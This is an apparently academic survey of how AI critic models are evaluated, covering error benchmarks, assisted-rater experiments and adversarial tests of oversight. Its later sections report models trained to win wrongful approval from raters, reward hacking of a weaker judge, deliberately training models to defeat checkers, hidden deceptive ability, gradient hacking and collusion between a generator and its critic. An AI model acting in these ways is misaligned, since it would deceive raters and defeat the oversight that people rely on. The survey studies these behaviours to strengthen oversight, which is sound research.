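A critic must label each solution correct or flawed and describe any error it finds. A Claude model then checks whether the critic's description matches the expert's. The best results were as follows:

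| Material | Verdicts (F1) | Flawed items where the critic named the expert's error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 93.7% | 80.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 79.9% | 69.1% |
| Mathematics | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Arguments about code | 97.0% | 76.8% |

The two columns use different measures, so the gap between them means little by itself. (F1 here treats correct solutions as the positive class, the opposite of *CriticBench*.) Comparisons between models are more informative. GPT-4o's verdicts on the science questions were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was clearly worse at naming the error, a difference that a test of verdicts alone would have missed.

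The coding set also shows that it is hard to notice when a correct verdict rests on faulty reasoning. Of the arguments in the test that reached the correct verdict on a program, 316 were sound and 294 were faulty. The models had to argue both sides, so critics that aren't assigned a side may produce fewer faulty arguments. When Recchia and colleagues asked other models what was wrong with the 294 faulty arguments, the best model gave the same explanation as the experts in 40.1% of cases. Human programmers did so in 26.4% of cases on a slightly larger set. If skilled readers often miss faulty reasoning behind a correct verdict, a quick look through a critic's output is unlikely to show how common the problem is.

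Scoring by location has its own weakness because it depends on one expert's description of the error. Recchia and colleagues estimated the effect by giving the model o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asking for the first error. o3 named the same error as the expert in 78.5% of the science questions and 90.5% of the mathematics questions. Some of the remaining cases are probably real misses, but others are disagreements about where an argument first goes wrong. The best critic's score of 69.1% in science is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

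The location score also leaves out false alarms, because it covers only flawed solutions. A critic that reports errors in sound solutions gets a lower score for its verdicts but not for location. Each new set of answers also needs new expert annotations, so natural errors marked this way are no longer easy to keep up to date.

### Checking whether the correction works

To avoid expert annotation, Tang and colleagues judged a critique by its results. In their benchmark, a model reads a question and another model's solution, criticises the solution step by step and writes a corrected version. The model gets a point if the corrected version ends in the right answer.

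The test has 2,093 solutions to questions from five mathematics tests and three multiple-choice tests. The researchers left out questions that every model in their pool had answered correctly. When several models had got a question wrong, the researchers used the solution from the strongest of them, because weak models' wrong solutions often contain too little reasoning to criticise. When several models had got a question right, they used the weakest one's solution, which was more likely to include doubtful steps. About half the solutions are right, so a model that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%.

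OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini did best, with an average of 65.6%. The other five models scored between 55.1% (GPT-4o) and 61.0% (Mistral Large). On graduate-level science questions, all six scored below 50%, which means they spoiled more right answers than they repaired wrong ones. Neither a verdict score nor a location score would show this damage directly. When the models criticised their own solutions, only o1-mini's average improved, by 3.3 points.

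A critic that rejects a wrong solution for an invented reason usually earns no point, because correcting a step that wasn't the source of the error seldom leads to the right answer. But a model can also get the right answer by ignoring the given solution and solving the problem itself. Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct averaged 58.7% when it corrected other models' solutions and 67.6% when it solved the problems from scratch, so it would have ranked first if it had ignored every solution it was given.

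Tang and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that models were correcting solutions by solving the problems themselves, without relying on their critiques. They wrote a check for models that solve the problem before criticising the solution, or that work around an error instead of fixing it. In a manual review of 100 responses, 98 followed the required format. But a model can write its critique first and still get the right answer by solving the problem independently. Correction scores therefore become less informative about critiques as models get better at solving problems.

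One remedy is to give a separate model critiques from different sources and have it make the corrections. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with two models, InternLM2-20B and Llama-2-70B. Each corrected answers to mathematics and coding problems using its own feedback, the other model's feedback and feedback that human annotators had revised. These are the shares of corrections that passed.

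| Source of the feedback | InternLM2-20B corrects | Llama-2-70B corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| Human annotators | 50.5% | 42.3% |

Both correctors ranked the three sources in the same order, which is good evidence that correction scores can rank critics when the corrector stays the same. But identical human feedback led to pass rates eight points apart with the two correctors, so scores from different correctors are not comparable.

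Lan and colleagues also tested corrections made without feedback. Across their models, 14.4% of these passed, compared with 13.0% when models used their own feedback, so the models' critiques of their own work didn't help on such problems. With human feedback, 43.7% passed. But that feedback had an unusual advantage: GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first drafts with access to the correct answers, and some of those answers may have ended up in the feedback. A critique that just gives the solution would do extremely well on this measure without identifying any error.

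### Errors that people have already caught

Natural errors often come from records of errors that people have reported. For their natural test set, McAleese and colleagues used programming answers that a rater had scored low, with a clear explanation of what was wrong. They found these bugs less severe on average than the planted ones and easier to catch, which is not surprising because someone had already caught each of them once.

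The selection makes a critic look better than it is at the job that matters most. For example, a collection of answers might contain 100 obvious errors, of which raters catch 80%, and 100 obscure errors, of which they catch 20%. A critic might catch 90% of the obvious errors and 40% of the obscure ones.

| Errors in the test | Obvious | Obscure | Critic's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 100 | 100 | 65% |
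| Errors that raters caught | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Errors that raters missed | 20 | 80 | 50% |

A critic helps raters most when it catches errors they would have missed. This critic catches only 50% of those errors, but a test on reported errors would put its recall at 80%.

A test suite avoids this bias, since a program fails a test whether or not anyone has spotted the bug. McAleese and colleagues tried this with hard competition problems. ChatGPT rarely solved them, so the researchers sampled many solutions and paired some that passed the tests with some that failed. Their critics could not spot the bugs in the failing ones. The researchers suspect this was because they had used far more computation to find the solutions than to criticise them. The result dates from 2024 and is weak evidence of how current critics would do, but the method still works for any task with a good test suite.

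Researchers can also look for missed errors in work that has already passed review. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". CriticGPT had been trained to critique code, but most of these answers were not code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

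The 24% is the share of flagged answers in which a reviewer confirmed a serious problem, which makes it a form of precision. It is not CriticGPT's recall, because nobody knows how many serious problems the "flawless" answers contained. The measure is strict in that nitpicks do not count, but it may be generous because the reviewers had just read the critic's argument and could have accepted some false claims.

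The 24% refers to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the 6% to "flawless" answers in general, so the comparison doesn't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding problems either. Flagged answers are probably worse than average, so a second rater would have marked down more than 6% of them even without help. Suppose unaided raters would have marked down 15% of the flagged answers. Half of the 18-point difference would then come from the choice of answers and half from showing reviewers the critique. Separating the two effects requires a third group of reviewers, who see the flagged answers without the critiques.

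The total number of problems found depends on how many answers the critic flags. If it flagged a quarter of them, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of all answers, as many as a second rater would find by reading everything, but with much less work. If it flagged three quarters, the total would be 18% of all answers.

Even with these limits, the audit is valuable evidence for testing on natural errors. It found hundreds of problems that a paid rater had overlooked in data meant for training a real product, which planted errors could not have revealed. McAleese and colleagues also improved the yield by starting with the critiques scored highest by their reward model, a model trained to predict raters' preferences, because those critiques were more likely to contain a real problem and less likely to contain an invented one.

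### When the answer key is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the tester knows which answers are right. Annotators working on *CriticBench* found questions about dates with no correct answer option. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, which took its questions from an established test set, experts marked only 222 of the 319 items as reliable, meaning that the question and its answer options were clear enough to use. A tester who had trusted the test set would have scored critics on the other 97 as well.

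Experts are also an imperfect standard. The medical labels combine the views of several clinicians. When one clinician did the critics' task alone, the verdicts had an F1 of 54.8%, and the clinician named the recorded error in 34.4% of the flawed solutions. A single clinician would have labeled many of the solutions differently.

A critic can also be scored wrongly even when the answer key has the right final answer. Some solutions reach the correct answer through a faulty step, and *CriticBench*'s annotators flagged these. Without such flags, a critic that correctly rejects a solution because of its faulty step is scored as raising a false alarm. The same happens when a program passes an incomplete test suite and the critic reports a bug that the tests do not cover.

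Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with known answers. They required agents to give numerical results, because using a language model to compare formulas would have added another source of error. Even with this precaution, they discovered after the final runs that two problems had not fully specified their conventions. They changed the key so that correct answers in the alternative conventions the agents had used would not be marked wrong, and they warn that they may have missed other ambiguities. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right, so even one or two faulty entries in the key could have outnumbered its real mistakes.

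The effect on a test of critics is easy to calculate. Suppose models answer a share *a* of the questions correctly and the key is wrong for a share *e* of them. If wrong answers never happen to match a wrong key, the share of supposedly wrong answers that are in fact right is

$$\frac{a\,e}{a\,e+(1-a)}$$

A perfect critic would approve these answers, and the tester would count each approval as a missed error. The results below are for a key that is wrong for 2% of the questions.

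| Questions the model answers correctly | "Wrong" answers that are in fact right | Measured recall of a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 90% | 15% | 85% |
| 98% | 49% | 51% |

An answer key that works well for testing critics on a mediocre model is useless for testing them on a very good one. With the very good model, a critic that has learned to agree with the key's mistakes would score higher than one that is always right.

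Testers can have experts recheck the cases where the critic and the answer key disagree, but rechecking only those cases can raise the critic's score and never lower it. A fair review also includes a sample of the cases where they agree, since both may have made the same mistake. Shao and colleagues' training process has a similar problem. In its last two rounds, models replaced the human annotators, and a proof got full marks if repeated checks found no legitimate problem. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but if the verifier never notices a proof's flaw, that proof is labelled correct in the verifier's own training data.

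## The case for measuring the assisted rater rather than the critic

Developers build critics to help people judge AI outputs more accurately. Recall and precision describe the critic's comments, but a rater makes the judgement. On this view, evaluations should measure how often raters are right with and without the critic.

The same critic can make raters more or less accurate, depending on which of its comments they believe. Suppose raters judge 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones. Alone, they reject 50 of the flawed answers and accept 90 of the sound ones, so they are right 70% of the time. The critic then points out the error in 35 of the 50 flawed answers they accepted, and reports a nonexistent error in 20 of the 90 sound answers they accepted. If raters believe 60% of these true comments and 25% of the false ones, they reject 21 more flawed answers and 5 more sound ones, and their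 accuracy rises to 78%. If they believe 40% of the true comments and 80% of the false ones, they reject 14 more flawed answers and 16 more sound ones, and their accuracy falls to 69%. The critic's comments are identical in both cases, so a test of the critic alone could not distinguish them.

### The three-arm experiment

An experiment on assistance needs three arms. Raters judge answers alone in one arm and with the critic's comments in another. In the remaining arm there is no rater, and the critic's own verdict counts as the judgement. Comparing assisted with unassisted raters shows whether the critic helps. Comparing assisted raters with the critic alone shows whether the person adds anything, which a two-arm experiment would leave open. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses the term "complementarity" for the case where the team makes less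 error than either the human or the AI:

$$L_{\text{team}}<\min(L_{\text{human}},\,L_{\text{AI}})$$

where *L* is the average error against known answers.

Such tests grew out of "sandwiching", which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts check the results at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with an answer key in place of the experts. On difficult exam questions, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with a chat assistant, which scored at most 66% by itself. The assistant answered questions rather than criticising answers, and only four people's results counted for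 each task.

The answer key has to come from people who have not seen the AI's opinion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw the suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. When the researchers scored a model against these labels, its F1 on some labels was up to 0.56 higher than when they scored it against labels from unassisted people. An experiment on critics that used such a key would favour the assisted arm, because the same AI would have influenced both the raters and the key.

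Each rater should also see a given answer in only one arm, chosen at random. Otherwise the assisted group may contain better raters. Jain and colleagues split their fact-checkers into ten non-overlapping groups, one unassisted and nine with different displays of the AI's output. They also collected a new unassisted baseline at the same time instead of reusing an earlier one, because raters improve with practice. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, recruited for each condition separately and could not establish that assignment was random, so they treat the differences between their conditions as observational.

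Shi and colleagues also describe two data-handling mistakes that would have distorted the comparison. They score the majority view of several raters, and on one dataset, ratings left over from earlier work gave the unassisted group about seven ratings per question, while the assisted groups had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately. If raters are independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. The extra ratings made assistance look harmful until the researchers removed them. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of formatting, but almost none from one of the assisted groups, whose interface enforced the expected format. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of assistance on that dataset.

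Studies should record how long raters spend on each answer, because reading critiques takes time and the extra time alone may improve their ratings. If assisted raters take twice as long, the fair comparison is with unassisted raters who also get twice as long, or with two unassisted raters per answer.

### Accuracy where the AI is right and where it is wrong

A single figure for assisted accuracy can hide a loss. Shi and colleagues therefore split the rater's accuracy by whether the AI was right:

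$$q_1=P(\text{rater right}\mid\text{AI right})\qquad q_0=P(\text{rater right}\mid\text{AI wrong})$$

If the AI is right on a share *a* of the answers, the rater's overall accuracy is

$$a\,q_1+(1-a)\,q_0$$

A rater who always copies the AI has a *q*<sub>1</sub> of 100% and a *q*<sub>0</sub> of zero. Over-reliance means following the AI where it is wrong and the rater would have done better alone. A rater who over-relies on the AI has a lower *q*<sub>0</sub> with assistance than without it.

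Shi and colleagues also define two shares of all the answers. The "opportunity" Ω is the share where the rater is right and the AI is wrong, so using the rater's judgement would correct an error. The "risk" *R* is the share where the rater is wrong and the AI is right, so using the rater's judgement would introduce an error.

$$\Omega=(1-a)\,q_0\qquad R=a\,(1-q_1)$$

Someone who always knew whether to believe the rater or the AI would be right whenever either was, so their accuracy would be *a* + Ω. That is Ω higher than the AI's accuracy and *R* higher than the rater's, so the gain over the better of the two is the smaller of Ω and *R*. The separate accuracies of the rater and the AI do not determine this gain. If both are right 80% of the time, the gain could be anything from zero, when they make exactly the same mistakes, to 20 percentage points, when they share no mistakes.

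For example, take a critic whose verdict is right on 80% of answers.

| | Rater alone | Rater with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the critic is right (*q*<sub>1</sub>) | 75% | 92% |
| Accuracy where the critic is wrong (*q*<sub>0</sub>) | 60% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 79.6% |
| Opportunity | 12% | 6% |
| Risk | 20% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy if one always knew whom to believe | 92% | 86% |

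The critic has made the raters almost eight points more accurate, but they catch only half as many of its mistakes as they did without help, and they are still slightly less accurate than the critic alone. Missing those mistakes matters particularly in training, because more errors now get past both the critic and the raters. Shi and colleagues found that real raters also corrected fewer of the AI's errors with assistance, even when their overall accuracy rose.

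Splitting the results can also show where an improvement came from. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) picked out questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. About two thirds of the overall improvement came from questions the model got right. People had mostly adopted its right answers, and there was little sign that they had become better at catching its wrong ones.

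Splitting cases by whether the critic is right has to mean splitting them by whether its verdict on the answer is correct. This split is rough because, as Jain and colleagues point out, an AI can reach a wrong verdict while presenting accurate evidence, which may lead the rater to the correct judgement. The split also has to use the same AI verdicts in every arm, or raters in different arms would face different AI mistakes.

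### Summaries with a recorded flaw

Saunders and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on critics and raters in 2022. The task was to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the tension in a short story. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, so a reader could miss things.

Each question had three summaries. The critic model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and a misleading one. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that took readers a long time to notice, for instance by contradicting an obscure part of the text or leaving out an important but easily overlooked detail. The contractor also wrote down what was wrong with it, usually a single flaw.

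Six other contractors, none of whom had seen the text before, then worked on each question. Every summary went to one rater with help and one without. They had to write as many different critiques as they could think of, with no time limit. The assisted raters saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was. They could click on a critique to adopt it and then edit the wording, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

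Assisted raters wrote about 50% more critiques than unassisted raters. For model-written summaries, the share that received any critique rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These changes don't show that the raters became more accurate, because a rater who accepted every suggestion would also write more critiques and give lower ratings, even if all the suggestions were wrong. Saunders and colleagues recognized that they could not distinguish a good critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one.

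Recording each flaw before the critic or the raters saw the summary solved this problem, because a rater could not get credit for finding the flaw by adopting an invented complaint. The person who wrote each misleading summary checked whether the raters' critiques covered the flaw and judged whether each critique was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
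| Raters found the recorded flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Raters' critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques of other flaws, per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first two rows together show that the raters were not just accepting more suggestions regardless of quality, because the share of valid critiques hardly changed. A rater who adopted every suggestion would find the recorded flaw whenever the critic had mentioned it, but would also adopt the critic's bad suggestions, which would lower that share.

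Each figure in the first row has a standard error of 5 points, so the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points. The share of valid critiques held steady, but the raters wrote more critiques in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

In an earlier round, assistance did not slow raters down. They took an average of 6.3 minutes per summary without help, 5.8 minutes when shown four critiques and 6.3 minutes when shown eight. They also wrote more critiques with assistance, averaging 0.74 without help, 1.06 when shown four and 1.31 when shown eight.

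The experiment has gaps that a full three-arm design would fill. It had no critic-only arm, so it cannot show whether raters improved on the critic's list of suggestions or merely passed on part of it. Every summary with a recorded flaw was also bad by design, so the experiment measured how often raters found a flaw but not how often critiques led them to reject a sound summary.

### Teams of contractors and CriticGPT

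McAleese and colleagues compared code reviews written by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by contractors working with CriticGPT. The code contained naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had caught. The assisted contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Other contractors then rated the reviews. They had a description of the known bug but did not know who had written each review.

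| | Missed severe problems | Nitpicks and invented problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | most often | least often |
| CriticGPT alone | less often | most often |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | about as often as CriticGPT alone | in between |

Contractors wrote much more comprehensive reviews with CriticGPT's help than without it, so with only the two human arms, the result would look like a straightforward success for the critic. The critic-alone arm shows that the contractors did not make CriticGPT's reviews any more comprehensive, but they did reduce false and trivial claims. This is consistent with their edits. They often deleted the critic's comments, which raises precision when those comments are false, and less often added new ones, which is the only way to raise recall.

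A critic can also make fewer false claims on its own by writing shorter reviews, but it then misses more problems. McAleese and colleagues measured this tradeoff by varying the length of CriticGPT's reviews. The teams of contractors and CriticGPT achieved a better combination of few false claims and few missed problems than CriticGPT alone did at any length tested, so the contractors were doing more than shortening the reviews.

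Raters' overall preferences do not show this benefit. They preferred the teams' reviews to unaided contractors' reviews in 60% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided contractors' reviews in 63%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So whether to add a person depends on how much false claims harm whoever uses the review.

### Cost

Experiments with people take a lot of labour. Suppose unaided raters are right 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%, an experiment needs about 1,250 independent judgements in each of the two human arms. At fifty minutes each, the median time for the contractors' code reviews, this takes about 2,100 hours. Detecting a rise to 80% would take about 480 hours. A test on planted errors can score a new critic within hours if a model does the grading.

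Measuring the assisted rater is still only a proxy for what developers ultimately want to know, which is whether assisted ratings train a better model. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, then compare the results. They judged this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data. They also say this assumption might be false, because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

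Developers can save money by discarding weak critics with cheap tests and running the experiment only on the few that remain. Many tasks are also quicker than code review. The larger experiment would take 250 hours if each task took six minutes, as it did for Saunders and colleagues' raters. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. A company that already pays raters could mix answers with known verdicts into the raters' normal work and hide the critic's comments at random. Most of the extra cost would then be in establishing the verdicts.

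### One group of raters and one display

An experiment on assistance tests a critic together with particular people and a particular interface, and any of these can change. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each of two tasks. Without help, one person in each group did far better than the others and beat the model, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading task. The researchers excluded both because the design assumes that participants know less than the model, but an assistant that helps the other four in each group might well have done nothing for these two. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of assistance depended on which parts of the AI's output raters saw, and it disappeared once they had more practice.

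Defenders of this view can reply that these differences are real. If a critic helps novices but not experts, a developer needs to know that, and a single score for the critic would not show it. The remedy is to test the people who will do the work, with the display they will use, and to repeat the test as they gain experience. Reporting the raters' unassisted accuracy also lets readers judge how similar their own raters are. Tests of the critic alone are still easier to repeat, since anyone can rerun them on the same material years later. A test of assisted novices can't be repeated with the same people, because they will no longer be inexperienced.

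### Finding flaws and judging correctly

Raters who find more flaws do not necessarily make better decisions. In RLHF they usually choose between two answers, and a critic can find something wrong with both. If its comments lower the ratings of good and bad answers equally, the choice stays the same.

McAleese and colleagues tested directly whether critiques help people make the right decision, using their pairs of passing and failing competition solutions. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the passing solution and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices, but the critic had missed the bugs, so the result is weak evidence about whether a critic that finds them would help.

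Saunders and colleagues had also started by asking people to compare answers, using the consensus of five unaided people as a proxy for ground truth. Critiques written by humans made a single rater significantly more accurate. The model's critiques produced only small gains that could have been noise, so they switched to counting flaws, which needed less data to show an effect. The result with human critiques suggests that comparisons can show when critiques help, and that either the model's critiques in 2022 were not yet good enough or the experiment was too small to detect their effect.

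This objection is a good reason not to treat the number of flaws found as the final outcome, but experiments can still measure raters by including sound answers and scoring the raters' decisions. The objection also weakens the evidence usually cited for critics, because the rise from 27% to 45% and the more comprehensive reviews by CriticGPT teams both concern finding flaws. Xu and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues measured correct answers, but they gave people a general assistant or suggested answers rather than a critic's comments.

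## The case for testing critics on outputs built to mislead

Training a model on raters' judgements changes the errors that a critic has to catch. In RLHF, outputs earn little reward when their errors are caught, so those errors become rarer, while errors that raters and critics miss go unpenalised. A critic's recall on errors collected before training can therefore overstate how well it protects raters afterwards. On this view, the decisive test of a critic is whether it catches misleading outputs.

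The mix of errors can shift even if the model never makes a new kind of error. Suppose each round of training shrinks every kind of error by the share that the critic catches. If kind *k* starts out as a share *w*<sub>k</sub> of all errors and the critic's recall on it is *r*<sub>k</sub>, its recall on the errors left after *t* rounds is

$$\text{recall}_t=\frac{\sum_k w_k(1-r_k)^t\,r_k}{\sum_k w_k(1-r_k)^t}$$

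A model might make 100 calculation errors and 100 misreadings, and a critic might catch 95% of the calculation errors and 45% of the misreadings.

| Rounds of training | Calculation errors left | Misreadings left | Critic's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 70% |
| 1 | 5 | 55 | 49% |
| 2 | fewer than 1 | 30 | 45% |

The model has improved, since only about 30 of the 200 errors remain. But the critic now catches about 14 of them, and a developer who still assumed that it catches 70% would estimate that only 20 remain. Recall falls similarly when contractors keep only the planted bugs that a critic misses, but training repeats the selection many times and can also teach the model new ways to make wrong answers look right.

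### Models trained to win approval

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people in 2024, using models with about 7 billion parameters. For reading questions, they trained the model with rewards from a second model that predicted people's judgements. One version of this reward model had learned from judgements of answers to the same kind of question, and the other from general preferences about chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled how students in the pilot had checked programs. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training.

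| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Wrongful approvals rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions with the specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming, while the models' answers became hardly any more accurate. The first two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. Carelessness probably doesn't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved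 and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the rise, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Answers like these would make a good test set for critics. Each question has one wrong answer from before training and one from after, and an answer key or test suite confirms that both are wrong. Comparing a critic's recall on the two sets would show how much of its ordinary performance it keeps when answers are misleading. The after-training set also contains the errors that raters most need help catching.

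The choice of critic should take into account how the answers mislead. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked more relevant. The programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote. A critic that relies on the same signs as the raters would probably miss these errors too, but one that checks quotations against the passage or tries unusual inputs might catch them. Wen and colleagues noted that most research on helping raters had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, and named the misleading summaries in Saunders and colleagues' study as an exception.

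The closest later experiment on critics used much stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the rater and rewarded solutions it judged correct. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training.

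They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines recall and the false alarm rate in one number:

$$\text{MCC}=(\text{recall}-\text{false alarm rate})\sqrt{\frac{b\,(1-b)}{f\,(1-f)}}$$

Here *b* is the share of solutions that are wrong and *f* is the share the judge rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. For example, a judge that rejects 80 of 100 wrong answers and 10 of 100 right ones scores 0.70. If it later rejects only 40 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, it scores 0.42.

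Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and its approval of the solutions kept rising while their accuracy declined. The researchers added a critic that saw each solution and argued against it. The same model served as both solver and critic, and the critic earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. With this critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not collapse afterwards.

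This critic kept learning as the solver changed. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues instead used existing models as critics without further training, and the results were similar to or worse than those with no critic. A critic that isn't trained further could have good recall on ordinary errors but offer little protection once a generator adapts to it. The paper gives no figures for these runs, so they are only suggestive.

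The trained critic also learned to persuade. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late training it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for rejections. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it got the solution rejected on almost all problems. A test that contained only wrong solutions would have counted all those rejections as successes.

### Training a model to defeat the checkers

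Testers don't have to wait for ordinary training to produce misleading outputs. AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately training a model to produce them and seeing whether the oversight process, meaning the raters together with any critics, can cope. Most adversarial tests look for inputs that make a model fail. This one looks for models that make the oversight fail. Its reward combines the process's score with a more reliable score that the process cannot see:

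$$R=\alpha R_{\text{oversight}}-(1-\alpha)R_{\text{true}}$$

Suppose both scores are 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and α is one half. A wrong answer that wins approval earns 0.5. A right answer that wins approval earns 0, as does a wrong answer that the checkers reject. With α at 1, the formula reduces to ordinary training for approval. The tester lowers α step by step and looks for the worst model whose approval rating is still in the normal range for an ordinarily trained model. If that model's answers are bad, the process could not have ruled it out. If determined attempts find no such model, the tester has some evidence that the process is adequate for this model and this kind of task.

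The test works only where testers know the truth. Sometimes they can learn it from a slower and more expensive check. They can also withhold information from the raters, for instance by asking them to judge forecasts about past events using only what people knew at the time. Or they can look for a failure that leaves visible evidence but is as hard to get past the checkers as the failure they are worried about.

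One objection is that such a test relies on weaker models resembling stronger ones. Supporters reply that developers should run the test on each new model they intend to use, in the setting where they intend to use it. Developers would then not need to extrapolate from weak models to strong ones, but they would still have to extrapolate from tasks with known answers to tasks without them.

A model might also hide its ability to deceive during the test. Supporters reply that training rewards successful deception, which pushes the model to stop holding back. This works poorly when the model succeeds too rarely for training to reward it much. In the extreme case, a model could manipulate its own training ("gradient hacking") and so manipulate any test for that ability. Supporters answer that a model would probably learn easier, related skills first, and that developers can test for those. No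 experiment has settled whether abilities appear in that order.

A further problem is that the critic may be a copy of the model it reviews, and the two could cooperate. Testers would then have to try to defeat the generator and critic as a single system. Every formal procedure the proposal's authors have tried for this has counterexamples, although they think people would recognise a clear failure if they saw one.

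A small experiment based on the word game CodeNames illustrates this kind of test. One player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to the good words and away from the bad ones. The true score is the number of good words the partner picks before a bad one. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to give clues and wrote simple programs to act as overseers, each with a known flaw. The "negligent" overseer ignored two of the four bad words. The "biased" overseer considered all four but underestimated how well two of them matched the clue. In some runs, a critic claimed that the partner would pick a particular bad word before one of the clue's intended words, and the overseer only had to check that claim.

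| Overseer | True score after ordinary training | True score with added reward for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent, no critic | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Biased, no critic | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Negligent, with critic | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased, with critic | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Without a critic, the clues became much worse, but the negligent overseer's estimate of the score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. The critic solved this problem by pointing out words the overseer would have ignored. It could not correct the biased overseer, which misjudged the critic's claims the same way it misjudged the clues. So a critic that makes up for what raters overlook may still fail to correct their misunderstandings.

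The biased overseer looks fairly safe in the last row partly because the model was a weak attacker. When the researchers replaced it with a search over possible clues, the true score with the biased overseer and the critic fell from 2.25 to 1.16. Passing an adversarial test therefore means little unless the attacker was strong. The game is also easier for critics than most real tasks, because an overseer without the bias can check a claim with a simple comparison.

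### Does telling the truth pay?

A cheaper test has a model argue for the right answer and then for the wrong one, and compares how much the judge believes it each time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call the result the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\top}-\log p_{\bot}$$

Here *p*<sub>⊤</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and *p*<sub>⊥</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29, so the model does better by telling the truth. A negative difference would mean it does better by lying.

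The agent score difference is meant to expose a weakness of ordinary accuracy tests, which is that a judge can score well without checking anything. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose a side on primary-school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge that accepted whatever the model argued would therefore also be right more than 90% of the time. Its agent score difference would be zero, because it would accept an argument for a wrong answer just as readily.

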